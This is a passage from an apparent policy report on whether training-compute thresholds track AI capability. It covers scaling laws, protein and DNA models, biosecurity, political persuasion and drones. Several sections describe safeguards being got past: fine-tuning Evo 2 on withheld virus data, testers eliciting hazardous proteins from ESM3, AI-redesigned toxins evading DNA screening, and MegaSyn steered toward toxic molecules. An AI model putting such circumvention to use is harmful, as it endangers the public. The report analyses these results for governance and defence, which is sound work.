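Here x is compute, data or model size, and y is the error or another measure of performance. The constant a is the floor, b sets the height of the curve, d is where the curve bends, and f determines how gradual the bend is. When x is well below d, the bracket is close to 1, which leaves an ordinary power law with exponent c0. When x is well above d, the last factor is close to (x/d)^(−c1), so the exponent becomes c0 + c1. If c1 is negative enough to make this sum negative, the error starts to rise again. Each additional bend adds another bracket with three more constants.

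The formula needs six constants for even one bend, and Caballero and colleagues acknowledge that with enough bends it can match any smooth curve. They therefore judged it by its predictions for larger scales than those used in the fit. It beat four simpler formulas on 69% of 72 image-recognition cases and 75% of 20 language cases, though the best of the five predictions can still be inaccurate. On some cases the simpler formulas did better. When one network had to recognise everyday objects from ten examples per category, the new formula's error was 0.20 on a logarithmic scale, compared with 0.14 for a plain power law.

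An addition experiment by Caballero and colleagues shows the limits of forecasting. They trained a tiny transformer to add four-digit numbers, using between 144 and 1,008 example sums, and averaged more than 1,000 training runs at each size. At around 415 examples, the error began to fall much faster. To predict the rest of the curve accurately, they needed results from training sets of at least 720 examples. When they simulated the same curve without noise, as if they had unlimited training runs, they still needed results from training sets of at least 415 examples.

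The formula explains why. For a sharp bend with f = 0.05 and c1 = 2, (x/d)^(1/f) at half the scale of the bend is 0.5^20, or about one millionth. The curve there differs from an unbent power law by about one part in ten million, which is too small for any real experiment to detect. At twice the scale of the bend, the error above the floor is only a quarter of what the unbent law predicts.

A gradual bend gives more warning than a sharp one. Once the data includes the bend, forecasts can be accurate far beyond the largest scale in the fit. Caballero and colleagues report one accurate prediction at more than 100,000 times that scale. But a developer whose results so far lie on a straight line can't rule out a sharp bend just beyond the largest run. Small runs therefore can't prove that a larger run will lack a given ability.

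### The protein models that stopped improving

Protein models are a well-documented case in which loss keeps falling but performance on an important task does not improve. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 kinds, and a protein language model treats this chain as text. The model is typically trained to predict a hidden 15% of the amino acids from the rest. Meta released one widely used family, ESM-2, in six sizes from 8 million to 15 billion parameters.

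Biologists use these models to guess whether a mutation will damage a protein. They hide one amino acid and compare two of the model's probabilities:

score = log p(mutant amino acid) − log p(natural amino acid)

A score near zero suggests a harmless mutation, and a strongly negative score suggests a harmful one. The ProteinGym benchmark compares these scores with 217 sets of laboratory measurements using rank correlation, which is 1 if the model ranks the mutations in the same order as the measurements and 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

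The loss of ESM-2, a protein language model, falls as the model gets larger, as a scaling law would suggest. In *HyPLM Technical Report*, Lin, Zhou and Zhou (2026) measured a loss of 1.820 on 479 held-back proteins for the version with 650 million parameters, 1.667 for 3 billion, and 1.561 for 15 billion. Trained on the same number of amino acids, the largest of these takes about 23 times the compute of the smallest. But in *Understanding Language Model Scaling on Protein Fitness Prediction*, Hou, Liu and colleagues (2025; published in *Nature Computational Science* in 2026) found that the 650-million model beats both larger ones on the 154 ProteinGym experiments that suited their analysis. *Efficient inference, training, and fine-tuning of protein language models* also reports that performance peaks at 650 million parameters on ProteinGym's 94 human proteins, though that test draws on the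 same benchmark.

The evidence that scores level off as models grow is stronger than the evidence that they decline, because gaps of one or two hundredths are hard to tell from chance. Lin, Zhou and Zhou tested their own model, HyPLM-Flash, which has 652 million parameters and scores 0.409 on the full benchmark. The 650-million-parameter ESM-2 scores 0.006 higher, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 0.010 lower to 0.025 higher. HyPLM-Flash is also statistically tied with the ESM-2 models of 3 billion and 15 billion parameters.

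Other families mostly show the same pattern. *protein lms*, by the blogger arogozhnikov (2026), summarises a 2025 post in which Pascal Notin, a creator of ProteinGym, found that performance levels off after about 1 billion parameters and declines after 5 billion. According to the same blog, ProSST, a model that also uses the protein's three-dimensional structure, does best on practical tasks at about 110 million parameters, although its loss keeps falling in larger versions. But Ankh3 does better overall with 6 billion parameters than with 2 billion, and ProGen3 usually keeps improving with size once its developers have tuned it for the task.

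### Why a lower loss doesn't help

Hou and colleagues trace the plateau to the probabilities the model assigns to amino acids. If a model gives all 20 amino acids the same probability, every mutation scores zero. If it gives the natural amino acid 99.9%, the other 19 share the remaining 0.1%, and a typical mutation scores about −10. In both cases, the model can't distinguish the positions where a mutation does damage from the rest.

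A similar pattern appears in PTEN, a well-studied human protein in which about 20% of mutations are harmful. The smallest ESM-2 model scores nearly all mutations close to zero, and the largest gives most of them strongly negative scores. The version with 150 million parameters separates harmful mutations from harmless ones, and its scores have correlations of 0.55 with cell growth and 0.46 with the protein's stability. For the smallest and largest models, both correlations are below 0.3.

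Across the 154 experiments, performance peaks when the model's loss on the natural protein is about 1.2, which corresponds to a typical probability of 0.3 for the right amino acid. Near that level, all sizes of ESM-2 do about equally well, but larger models have a loss below it on more proteins. Hou and colleagues suggest that the models memorise some proteins instead of learning which positions evolution has preserved in related ones. To test this, they compared the largest ESM-2 with EVE, a method that trains a separate small model on the relatives of each protein. ESM-2 scored an average of 0.47 in the 69 experiments where the two agreed well about which amino acids are predictable, and 0.23 in the 34 where they agreed poorly. This correlation fits the explanation but doesn't show that memorisation causes the poor scores.

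A simpler explanation is a shortage of data. *Medium-sized protein language models perform well at transfer learning on realistic datasets* points out that Meta didn't increase the training data along with the size of ESM-2, which may have held back the larger versions. That may be part of the answer, but adding data doesn't reliably help either. In *Scaling and Data Saturation in Protein Language Models*, Spinner, DeBenedictis and Hudson (2025) tested 14 versions of the AMPLIFY model, each trained on a different year's edition of a large protein database. Scores rose and fell between the 2011 and 2024 editions, with a best yearly average of 0.38. They fell between 2018 and 2021, even though the database gained a billion sequences.

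Some of that movement may be due to chance, because AMPLIFY's developers trained each version only once. Hou and colleagues compared five copies of an older model, ESM-1v, that differ only in the random choices made during training. The loss differed by more than 0.5 between copies for about 10% of proteins, so models with the same training compute can produce quite different results for the same protein.

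The right kind of information helps much more than compute. A table that counts how often each amino acid occurs at each position in related proteins scores 0.36 on Hou's experiments, almost as high as the protein language model RITA-xl at 0.37. On the full benchmark, *Towards A Generative Protein Evolution Machine with DPLM-Evo* (2026) lists a score of 0.470 for PoET, which has only 200 million parameters but also takes related proteins as input. VenusREM, which uses both related proteins and structure, reaches 0.518. Laboratory data has a similar effect. When Spinner and colleagues fitted a simple regression to 10% of the measurements for each protein, the average correlation rose to 0.52, although some of that gain may come from testing on positions that were also in the training data.

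The plateau doesn't apply to every protein. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), the correlation for viral proteins rises by 0.196 as models grow from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Hou and colleagues expected this because viral proteins are scarce in the training data and the models haven't yet reached the point where a lower loss makes predictions worse.

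It doesn't apply to every use of the models either. *PFMBench* (2025) finds that ProteinGym scores don't correlate with how well models do after further training on labelled examples. *Fitness Landscape for Antibodies 2* looks at properties that matter for antibody drugs and finds that larger models do no better on binding or clumping, but slightly better on heat resistance.

### General models

For models such as those behind ChatGPT, the practical question is how closely training compute tracks overall ability. The research organisation Epoch AI measures overall ability with its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. A combined score should track compute more closely than scores on most individual tasks do, because irregularities on different tasks partly cancel out.

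Within one model family, training compute should be closely related to capability. The developer uses similar data and methods throughout, so models with a lower loss generally do better. That is why Meta could forecast Llama 3.1's score on science questions.

The correlation between training compute and capability is harder to interpret across developers. It is likely to be high over the whole history of language models because compute has grown so much. But it doesn't help much in comparing two recent models whose compute differs by a factor of two or three, where better data or methods can easily matter more.

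Outsiders also lack the compute figures they would need to check how well compute predicts capability. Erben and colleagues wrote in 2025 that, of the companies that had released reasoning models, including OpenAI and Anthropic, only the Chinese company DeepSeek had shared detailed information about its training methods or use of compute. Any correlation between compute and the Epoch index therefore has to rely on estimates of compute for most frontier models. If an estimate draws on a model's benchmark results, it will correlate with the index partly because both are based on benchmarks.

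Protein models allow a cleaner comparison because the size and training data of several models are public. Lin, Zhou and Zhou ran the same tests on the five models below, which all have about 600 million parameters. The last column shows how well each model identifies amino acids that end up close together when the protein folds.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Loss on held-back proteins | Mutation effects (ProteinGym) | Contacts in the folded protein |
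|---|---|---|---|---|
| HyPLM-Flash | 2.8×10^21 | 1.698 | 0.409 | 0.650 |
| ESM-2 650M | 3.9×10^21 | 1.820 | 0.415 | 0.392 |
| DPLM-650M | 4.3×10^21 | 1.961 | 0.410 | 0.394 |
| E1-600M | 1.5×10^22 | 1.811 | 0.420 | 0.645 |
| ESM C 600M | 2.1×10^22 | 1.720 | 0.406 | 0.434 |

Training compute varies by a factor of 7.5 across the models, but it doesn't predict their order in any other column. HyPLM-Flash used the least compute and has the lowest loss and the best score for contacts. Its developers ran the comparison, and they had also trained it briefly on protein structures, which probably helped with contacts. A count of operations doesn't capture differences in method like this extra training.

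For both protein and language models, a developer who scales up one method can use compute to forecast loss and, with more care, average performance. But compute is a poor guide to whether a model built by someone else, with different data and methods, has a particular skill. Erben and colleagues therefore recommend using compute to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models at a given time, and advise against using it to track specific levels of capability over the years.

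## How much compute do hazardous biological and chemical models need?

Some dangerous skills need very little training compute. The best-known example is an experiment at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, which looks for new drugs with MegaSyn, software that proposes molecules and scores them with neural networks. The organisers of a Swiss conference on chemical and biological weapons asked the company to speak about how such software could be misused. Fabio Urbina and Sean Ekins, who work there, had never considered the question, so they set MegaSyn to reward toxicity, which drug designers normally have it penalise.

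According to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, MegaSyn generated 40,000 molecules in under six hours on a 2015 Mac. No Mac of that year could do more than about ten trillion operations per second, so the run took at most about 2×10^17 FLOP, less than a forty-millionth of the 10^25 FLOP at which the EU's presumption begins. This estimate may leave out some of MegaSyn's training, which the company had done earlier for its ordinary business. But a rule about new training runs would have had little effect anyway, because the company already owned the software and only had to change its objective.

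The list included the nerve agent VX and other known chemical weapons, although the team hadn't entered VX's structure. So MegaSyn can find molecules that are lethal. Many of the new molecules scored as more toxic than VX, but those scores are predictions. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022), a press release from a co-author's university, calls all 40,000 "highly toxic", which goes beyond the evidence because nobody made or tested any of them. Urbina and Ekins were uneasy enough about the results to stop before narrowing the list.

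The experiment also left out the hard part of building a weapon. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biodefence at George Mason University, told Scientific American that past weapons programmes had repeatedly failed to achieve in practice what seemed possible in theory. Finding VX on the list is little help because chemists have known about it for decades, and the untested molecules would still have to be made. Elana Fertig of Johns Hopkins University thought the speed of the search could nonetheless help someone develop a weapon faster. Urbina and Ekins did show that proposing plausible poisons takes almost no compute.

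### Models of proteins and DNA

Biological models usually need more than a desktop computer, but most are still small. In *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, Sandbrink (2023) uses "biological design tools" to mean models that learn from biological data and help design proteins or other biological agents. He argues that chatbots mainly threaten to make biological weapons easier to develop by giving more people access to what experts already know, while design tools could help experts make something worse than any natural disease. Chatbots take far more compute to train, so compute rules treat the two very differently.

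RoseTTAFold, a popular open-source program that predicts the shapes of proteins, shows how little compute a useful design tool can need. Its developers trained it for four weeks on eight Nvidia V100 chips, which would have cost about $10,000 to rent. In *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools*, Moulange, Alexanian and colleagues (2023) estimate that the training took at most 3.7×10^20 FLOP, assuming each chip did about 19 trillion useful operations per second. They describe this as three orders of magnitude below 10^23 FLOP, the threshold that the US government had just set for biological models. The actual ratio is about 270, which still puts RoseTTAFold far below the threshold. A threshold low enough to cover RoseTTAFold would also apply to anyone who ran a single A100 chip at full speed for two weeks.

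The largest biological models take much more compute. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives*, from 2024, covers nearly a hundred models trained on protein, DNA or RNA sequences. One of them, xTrimoPGLM-100B, is a protein language model from Tsinghua University and the company BioMap Research. It has 100 billion parameters and was trained on a trillion tokens, so the rule from the first section gives 6×10^23 FLOP, about twice as much as GPT-3. That is six times the US threshold, and more than a dozen models were within a factor of ten of the threshold.

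At the time, the compute used for biological models was growing eight- to tenfold a year, so many more of them looked likely to exceed the threshold soon. Growth has since slowed. In a later analysis, Epoch AI estimated that the compute used for the largest protein language models had grown 3.7-fold a year since 2021, with a plausible range of 2.0 to 6.0. For more specialised protein models, which use about a tenth as much compute, the estimate was 2.2-fold a year since 2022. These estimates are based on only 18 and 17 models, respectively. Epoch had compute estimates for fewer than half of the 361 models in its dataset, and it fitted the trends only to the largest.

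In 2026, Epoch AI published a broader dataset of 1,196 models released since September 2024. Its researchers used language models to screen roughly 34,000 papers and extract the details, and fully checked only 72 notable models by hand. The few entries with a compute figure range from 10^17 to 10^24 FLOP, and the largest biological training runs use about a hundredth as much compute as those for frontier language models. About one model in five is fine-tuned from an existing one, most often ESM-2. A group that fine-tunes ESM-2 benefits from Meta's training run without repeating it.

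Only 3.2% of the 1,196 models have any documented safeguard, and more than half of that 3.2% are frontier language models. Of the models that are not frontier language models, 1.4%, or roughly 17, have one. Villalobos and Atanasov had found a share under 3% in Epoch's 2025 dataset. These percentages overstate the problem somewhat, because many biological models have no obvious harmful use and need no safeguard. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) cites a detailed assessment of 57 leading tools with a more worrying result. Of the tools that the assessors considered potentially dangerous, 61.5% were fully open source.

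Epoch's researchers also judge that the quantity and quality of data limit biological models more than compute does. They suspect that compute matters even less for abilities that someone could misuse. They didn't test this, but it fits the evidence from ESM-2, which gets no better at predicting the effects of mutations beyond 650 million parameters. In 2024, Epoch AI counted about 7 billion known protein sequences, some ten times as many as the leading models had used, but experimental data was much scarcer. The Protein Data Bank, the main collection of measured protein structures, had 213,000 entries and was growing by 6.5% a year.

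Viruses may be a partial exception, because predictions about viral proteins kept improving as models grew to 3 billion parameters. But training a model of that size on as much data as ESM-2 used takes only about 1.8×10^22 FLOP, which is well below the US threshold.

### Evo 2 and the viruses left out of its training

Evo 2 was the largest biological model when the Arc Institute, a nonprofit research organisation in California, released it with Nvidia in February 2025. It treats DNA as text with a four-letter alphabet and learns to predict the next letter. The larger of its two main versions has 40.3 billion parameters and learned from 9.3 trillion letters:

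6 × (40.3×10^9) × (9.3×10^12) ≈ 2.25×10^24 FLOP

*Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (Brixi, Durrant et al.) reports the same figure, which is about 22 times the US threshold for biological models. But Evo 2 would have needed 4.4 times as much compute to reach 10^25 FLOP and 44 times as much to reach 10^26, the threshold the same US order set for other models.

Evo 2 was trained on more than 2,000 H100 chips for several months, according to Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code* (2025). At $1.80 per chip-hour, running 2,000 chips for three months would cost nearly $8 million. An individual couldn't afford to train Evo 2, but anyone can download it, because its developers published the parameters, the code and the training data.

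| Model | What it works on | Training compute (FLOP) | Relative to 10^23 | Relative to 10^25 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoseTTAFold | Protein shapes | 3.7×10^20 | 1/270 | 1/27,000 | Moulange and colleagues |
| Evo 1 | DNA | 1.26×10^22 | 1/8 | 1/790 | Brixi and colleagues |
| xTrimoPGLM-100B | Proteins | 6×10^23 | 6 times | 1/17 | Epoch AI |
| ESM3, largest version | Proteins | 1.07×10^24 | 11 times | 1/9 | Brixi and colleagues |
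| Evo 2, 40 billion parameters | DNA | 2.25×10^24 | 22 times | 1/4.4 | Brixi and colleagues |

Evo 2, the biological model with the most training compute, had no measurable skill with human viruses because its developers deliberately withheld the data. They left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes people, animals, plants and fungi. On 18 sets of laboratory measurements of mutated proteins from human viruses, Evo 2's scores had no correlation with how well the proteins worked. When testers tried to make it generate human virus proteins, the output was effectively random. On bacterial and human proteins, it was competitive with leading protein language models.

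Further training can undo some of the protection gained by removing hazardous sequences from a model's training data. Brixi and colleagues warned of this when they released Evo 2, and Chan and colleagues describe a later study that confirmed it. After researchers fine-tuned Evo 2 on data from human viruses, it had a modest ability to identify variants of the COVID-19 virus that evade immunity. The fine-tuning used much less compute than Evo 2's original training, which was the largest training run in biology but hadn't given the model this ability. ESM3's developers had also removed hazardous sequences from its training data, but testers still got the model to reconstruct known hazardous proteins in a large fraction of attempts.

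### Designed viruses and disguised toxins

Biologists have already used models of this kind to design working viruses, though not viruses that infect people. In 2025, a team used Evo 1 and Evo 2 to write complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. They based the designs on ΦX174, a small, well-studied phage. Chan and colleagues report that laboratory tests yielded 16 viable phages with substantially new sequences. Training Evo 1 took about an eighth of the compute at the US threshold, so the rule would have covered only Evo 2.

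Designing a dangerous human virus would be much harder than designing these phages. ΦX174's genome has about 5,400 letters, compared with about 30,000 for the virus that causes COVID-19. Black and colleagues, whose work Chan and colleagues also review, found that the viable phages Evo 2 can produce remain close relatives of known ones. Other researchers found that the sequences Evo 2 generates lack some of the long-range organisation of natural genomes. A high-consequence human pathogen would also have to multiply in human cells, spread between people and cause severe disease, and a virus with a new sequence would not necessarily do any of these. No one has published a laboratory demonstration of a working new human pathogen designed with AI.

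Companies that make DNA to order screen orders by comparing them with known dangerous sequences. In the other prominent result from 2025, published in *Science*, Wittmann and colleagues used AI protein-design tools to produce altered versions of toxins and other proteins of concern, and existing screening software didn't reliably detect them. The team disclosed the weakness responsibly, and revised software caught substantially more of the altered proteins. In a separate evaluation of four screening systems, they found that some updated tools could detect proteins of concern, but warned that advances in protein design would soon require better tools.

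A protein redesigned to evade the software may no longer be toxic. Sandbrink anticipated this kind of evasion in 2023, but noted that it was unclear how difficult it would be to redesign a protein's sequence while preserving its function. The *Science* study is therefore good evidence that redesigned proteins can evade DNA screening, but weaker evidence that someone could obtain a working toxin this way. The screening companies could fix much of the problem themselves, without any limit on the design tools.

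### The US threshold at 10^23 FLOP

President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set a lower reporting threshold for biological models. Developers who trained a model "using primarily biological sequence data" with more than 10^23 operations had to tell the federal government about their cybersecurity, their red-team tests (deliberate attempts to elicit dangerous behaviour) and other measures against risk. For all other models, the threshold was 10^26 operations, a thousand times higher.

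A lower threshold for biology makes sense because biological models are much smaller than chatbots. On compute alone, it would cover xTrimoPGLM-100B, ESM3 and Evo 2. It would miss RoseTTAFold, Evo 1 and even the largest version of ESM-2, which took about 9×10^22 FLOP to train. The threshold could therefore give the government an overview of the largest biological models, but not of everything people can do with smaller ones.

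The word "primarily" also excluded models trained mostly on other data from the biology threshold. Meta's Galactica-120B, a language model for science, took more than 10^23 FLOP to train. Its training data included large biological databases but was mostly text, so Epoch AI concludes that the biology threshold probably didn't apply to it. Epoch also describes a hypothetical general model trained with 10^25 FLOP. Such a model would typically learn from about ten trillion tokens, and its developer could include every known protein sequence among them. If the 7 billion sequences averaged 200 amino acids, they would account for 1.4 trillion tokens, or 14% of the data. The model might be better at biology than a purely biological model that had to be reported, but its developer wouldn't have to report it because its training compute was below 10^26 FLOP.

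*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel et al., 2024) adds that developers can easily manipulate a definition based on the share of biological data. A developer with a trillion tokens of protein data could add slightly more than a trillion tokens of ordinary text. This would roughly double the compute, but the model would no longer count as biological.

A rule could close this gap by counting only the operations spent on biological data. In Epoch's example, 14% of 10^25 FLOP is 1.4×10^24 FLOP, or 14 times the biology threshold. The rule would still not cover RoseTTAFold and other small tools.

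### Why EU guidance leaves out most biological models

The EU's AI Act has no separate threshold for biology, and the official guidelines on the Act make it doubtful that biological models count as general-purpose models (Hopkins, 2025, *Biological AI Is Slipping Through Europe’s AI Law*). Under paragraph 17 of the guidelines, a model is general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate language, as text or audio, or turn text into images or video. The largest version of ESM3 took about ten times that much compute to train, but it generates proteins rather than any of these outputs.

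Only a general-purpose model can fall into the Act's category of models with systemic risk, whose developers must test them for dangers and reduce the risks they find. Developers of a model that fails the language test therefore do not have these duties, however much compute the model uses. This is odd because the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models lists biological attacks and accidents among the systemic risks.

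Hopkins, who advises on health security policy at Johns Hopkins University, sees two ways to bring biological models under the rules. The AI Office, which oversees the rules, could declare that protein and DNA sequences are a kind of language, though this seems a stretch because the guidelines specify text or audio. It could also use paragraph 20, which makes an exception for models that display "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. ESM3 could reasonably qualify because it works with the sequence, structure and function of proteins. But Hopkins worries that deciding model by model would produce uneven results and leave out models that nobody brings to the AI Office's attention.

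Neither change would have much effect on today's largest biological models. Evo 2 and ESM3 were both trained with less than 10^25 FLOP, so the presumption of high-impact capabilities wouldn't apply to them. They would be treated as ordinary general-purpose models, whose developers mostly have to keep documentation and share information. The stricter duties would apply to either model only if regulators individually classified it as a systemic risk.

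### Laboratory skill and the evidence of uplift

Some researchers think the evidence doesn't justify the current level of concern about biological AI. In their 2024 review, Peppin and colleagues describe a biological attack as a series of steps, from forming an intention and an idea to growing, testing and releasing a living agent. A design tool helps with the early steps at most. Creating a new pathogen still takes a well-funded team with expertise in several fields, and scientists from the Soviet weapons programme said even a new bacterial strain was very hard to produce. Peppin and colleagues found no known case of a biological AI tool causing real-world harm. They also expect biological AI to progress slowly and unevenly, because biological data is expensive to produce and companies keep much of it private.

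Peppin and colleagues nonetheless agree with Moulange and colleagues that compute thresholds are impractical for biological tools, because these tools need so little compute. The two groups differ on how urgent the danger is. Moulange's group proposes 25 other measures against misuse, while Peppin's group wants better evidence before governments impose requirements.

The review dates from December 2024, before Evo 2, the designed phages and the *Science* study. Those results weaken its claim that the tools' shortcomings keep the danger small. They weaken its argument about laboratory skill less, because skilled researchers still had to build and test the phages.

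Researchers have tested chatbots more directly by measuring uplift, which is how much better people do with AI than without it. Two early studies, one by the research organisation RAND with 45 participants and one by OpenAI with 100, asked people to plan a biological attack or answer questions about one. Neither found a statistically significant benefit from using a language model over the internet alone. Studies this small can miss a modest effect, and the models they tested are now old.

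In a randomised trial published in February 2026, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks modelled on parts of the work of producing a virus. According to Chan and colleagues, access to language models from mid-2025 didn't significantly improve participants' ability to complete the tasks, though those with access made modestly more progress on intermediate steps. This is the best available evidence that practical skill remains a barrier. The trial didn't cover newer models, and according to a later analysis, such studies understate the risk because they exaggerate how much depends on unwritten know-how.

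Results from computer-based tasks are quite different. In another 2026 study, which used eight sets of biosecurity tasks, novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. On a test of practical virology questions, the leading model answered 43.8% correctly, compared with 22.1% for virologists working within their own specialities. These results don't contradict the laboratory trial, because someone can get much better at answering questions about an experiment while remaining bad at doing it.

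The clearest evidence of uplift comes from general models, and training frontier ones takes enough compute to exceed the EU threshold. General models can also operate specialised tools for a user. Chan and colleagues report that Claude, Anthropic's general model, designed new binding proteins autonomously and that laboratory tests confirmed the designs. A threshold that misses a small design tool may therefore still cover the general model that lets a non-expert use it. If the main danger is that more people could do what experts already can, a high compute threshold looks fairly sensible.

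A compute threshold looks much worse if the danger is that experts could do something new. An expert can run RoseTTAFold or fine-tune Evo 2 without help from a frontier chatbot. Moulange and colleagues expect misuse of design tools to come first from well-resourced, technically competent groups, such as state weapons programmes, which are the least hindered by a lack of laboratory skill.

### Controlling data instead of compute

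If data limits what biological models can do, regulators could try to control the most hazardous data. The US order took a small step in this direction by telling federal agencies to review the security of their own biological data and calling for a study of the national-security implications of pathogen datasets. Chan and colleagues propose that developers check where their training data comes from, classify it by risk and exclude sensitive material such as restricted pathogen sequences. Evo 2 is the best evidence for this approach, because withholding one category of data removed an ability that the model would otherwise probably have gained from 2.25×10^24 FLOP of training.

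The same model shows the limits of relying on developers to filter their data. If the parameters and the missing data are both public, someone else can train the model further on that data. Much of the data is already available. In Epoch AI's 2026 dataset, 38 models used GISAID, a database of influenza and coronavirus sequences. About 2% of the 252 million entries in UniProtKB, a public protein database, are from viruses. That is some 5 million entries, though only some of them are from known pathogens.

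Controls would probably work better for data that researchers haven't yet published, especially new measurements of how particular mutations change what a virus can do. These measurements require laboratory work, so there are fewer places to monitor than computers able to train a small model. But vaccine researchers need much of the same information. During the COVID-19 pandemic, they used protein language models to predict which variants would spread or escape immunity, and restricting the data could slow that work in the next pandemic.

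## Which other harmful uses run on small models?

Models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP can, to some degree, persuade people politically, fly drones, fake intimate images, recognize faces and do some kinds of hacking. The evidence is best for persuasion, because researchers have tested models of many sizes on tens of thousands of people.

### Political persuasion

A small language model can write a political message about as persuasive as one from a much larger model. *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 720 messages written by 24 models on ten US policy issues. Each of 25,982 American adults read either a model's message, a human researcher's message, or, in the control group, no message. A message from a model of average size, about 38 billion parameters, moved opinion by 5.8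 percentage points.

In the study's main estimate, a tenfold increase in parameters added about 2.9 points. The best-fitting curve was flatter at the top and predicted a gain of less than one point from 300 billion to 3 trillion parameters. Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo, the two frontier models in the test, were not significantly more persuasive than Alibaba's Qwen1.5-7B. That model has 7 billion parameters and was trained on 4 trillion tokens, so its training took about 1.7×10^23 FLOP, a sixtieth of 10^25.

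The likely reason is that writing a short message takes little skill. Hackenburg and colleagues scored each model on whether its messages were readable, on topic and on the assigned side of the issue. This score predicted persuasiveness, while length, readability and emotional or moral language did not. The frontier models already had perfect scores, so a larger model has little room to improve. The analysis was exploratory, though, and can't establish the cause.

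Conversations leave more room for persuasive skill than single messages do. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss 707 political issues with language models, for nine minutes on average. OpenAI's GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than in a single 200-word message. Across all models, ten times the training compute increased persuasion by 1.59 points. At that rate, going from the 7.5×10^23 FLOP of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to 10^25 FLOP would add only 1.8 points.

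Post-training made a bigger difference. Two versions of GPT-4o, which probably took the same compute to train, differed by 3.5 points, the difference the fitted line predicts for a 160-fold increase in training compute. The newer version also beat Grok 3, which took an estimated twelve times as much compute to train.

Hackenburg and colleagues first fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations, which made no significant difference to how persuasive it was. They then used 56,283 conversations to train a second model to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind, and used it to choose from at least 12 replies that Llama generated at each turn. Llama's persuasive effect rose from about 6 points to about 9, level with the older version of GPT-4o, which took roughly 50 times as much compute to train.

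In the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025), Hackenburg concludes that fine-tuning can make very small models as persuasive as massive proprietary ones. The experiment doesn't quite show that, because Llama wrote the drafts but a fine-tuned GPT-4o, a frontier model, picked the best one. Anyone copying the method would need access to a model like GPT-4o, which its developer could refuse, or a smaller judge, which the study didn't test. They would also need tens of thousands of conversations with people whose opinions they had measured before and after. For a small group, collecting that data is probably harder than getting the compute.

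Frontier models are now more persuasive than people who persuade professionally. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) analysed 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours preparing and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinion by 8.3 points, and the AI systems moved it by 4.6 points more. In another experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence, and Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by 21.3 pence.

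All the AI persuaders in these experiments were frontier models, so nobody has shown that a small model can beat a champion debater. But it is plausible, because the AI systems' advantage seems to come from writing long replies quickly, which small models can also do. The AI systems wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited an AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching.

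Small models get more facts wrong than large ones, at least when their post-training is the same, but this may not make them much less persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues found that false claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as true ones, and that participants could hardly tell when a partner was making things up.

Five to ten months after the conversations, the AI systems' effect had also faded from 12.9 points to 1.9. The participants were paid volunteers who typically talked for 14 minutes, which is a lot to expect of a voter who gets an unsolicited message. The difficulty of reaching people and holding their attention may therefore limit a campaign more than the size of its model does.

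### Racing drones

Training a model to fly a drone very fast takes almost no compute. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes Swift, a system that steers a small four-propeller drone through a course of gates. Swift raced three human champions, won 15 of 25 races and set the fastest time. The network that flies the drone has only about 21,000 parameters. It takes in 31 numbers, such as the drone's speed and the position of the next gate, and outputs the total thrust and the rate of turn around each of three axes.

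The team trained it in 50 minutes on one workstation with an Nvidia RTX 3090, a graphics card for gamers. The card can do about 36 trillion operations per second, which sets a ceiling on the run:

50 × 60 × (3.6×10^13) ≈ 1.1×10^17 FLOP

That is about a ninety-millionth of 10^25, and the networks themselves used far less. Training involved 100 million steps of simulated flight and a second network of similar size that scored the first one's moves. The two networks have about 40,000 parameters in total, so 6 × N × D, with steps in place of tokens, gives 2.4×10^13 FLOP for one pass through the data. Even if training reused every step ten times, simulating the flight probably took most of the 50 minutes. Neither figure includes the separate network that detects gates in the camera image, or a shorter second round of training based on about 50 seconds of real flight.

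Swift could learn with so little compute because the simulator supplied unlimited practice and continuously scored the drone on its progress towards the next gate. Training this way also limits what Swift can do. It needs a map of the course, and its vision can fail if the light or the surroundings change. It doesn't take its opponent into account, and eight of its ten defeats involved a collision with the other drone or a gate. In Scimex's *Swift AI system can beat professional human drone pilots*, Guido de Croon lists wind and less clearly marked gates as further unsolved problems. A weapon would also have to recognise its target in a place it had never seen, which Swift never had to do.

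Weapons makers can avoid part of that problem by leaving the search to a person. In the war in Ukraine, both sides have used cheap attack drones that keep steering towards a target once the pilot has selected it, even if jamming cuts the radio link. The software only has to follow an object across the camera image for the last part of the flight. Its networks must be much smaller than a frontier language model because they have to run on a computer that a cheap drone can carry.

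### Faked images and face recognition

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, list sexual images made without the subject's consent among the well-documented misuses of AI. They add that systematic data on how common and how severe these harms are remains limited. The models that can produce such images are well below the thresholds for general models. Stable Diffusion, an image generator that anyone has been able to download since 2022, took about 150,000 hours of A100 time to train, according to its developers. At the chip's full speed that would be

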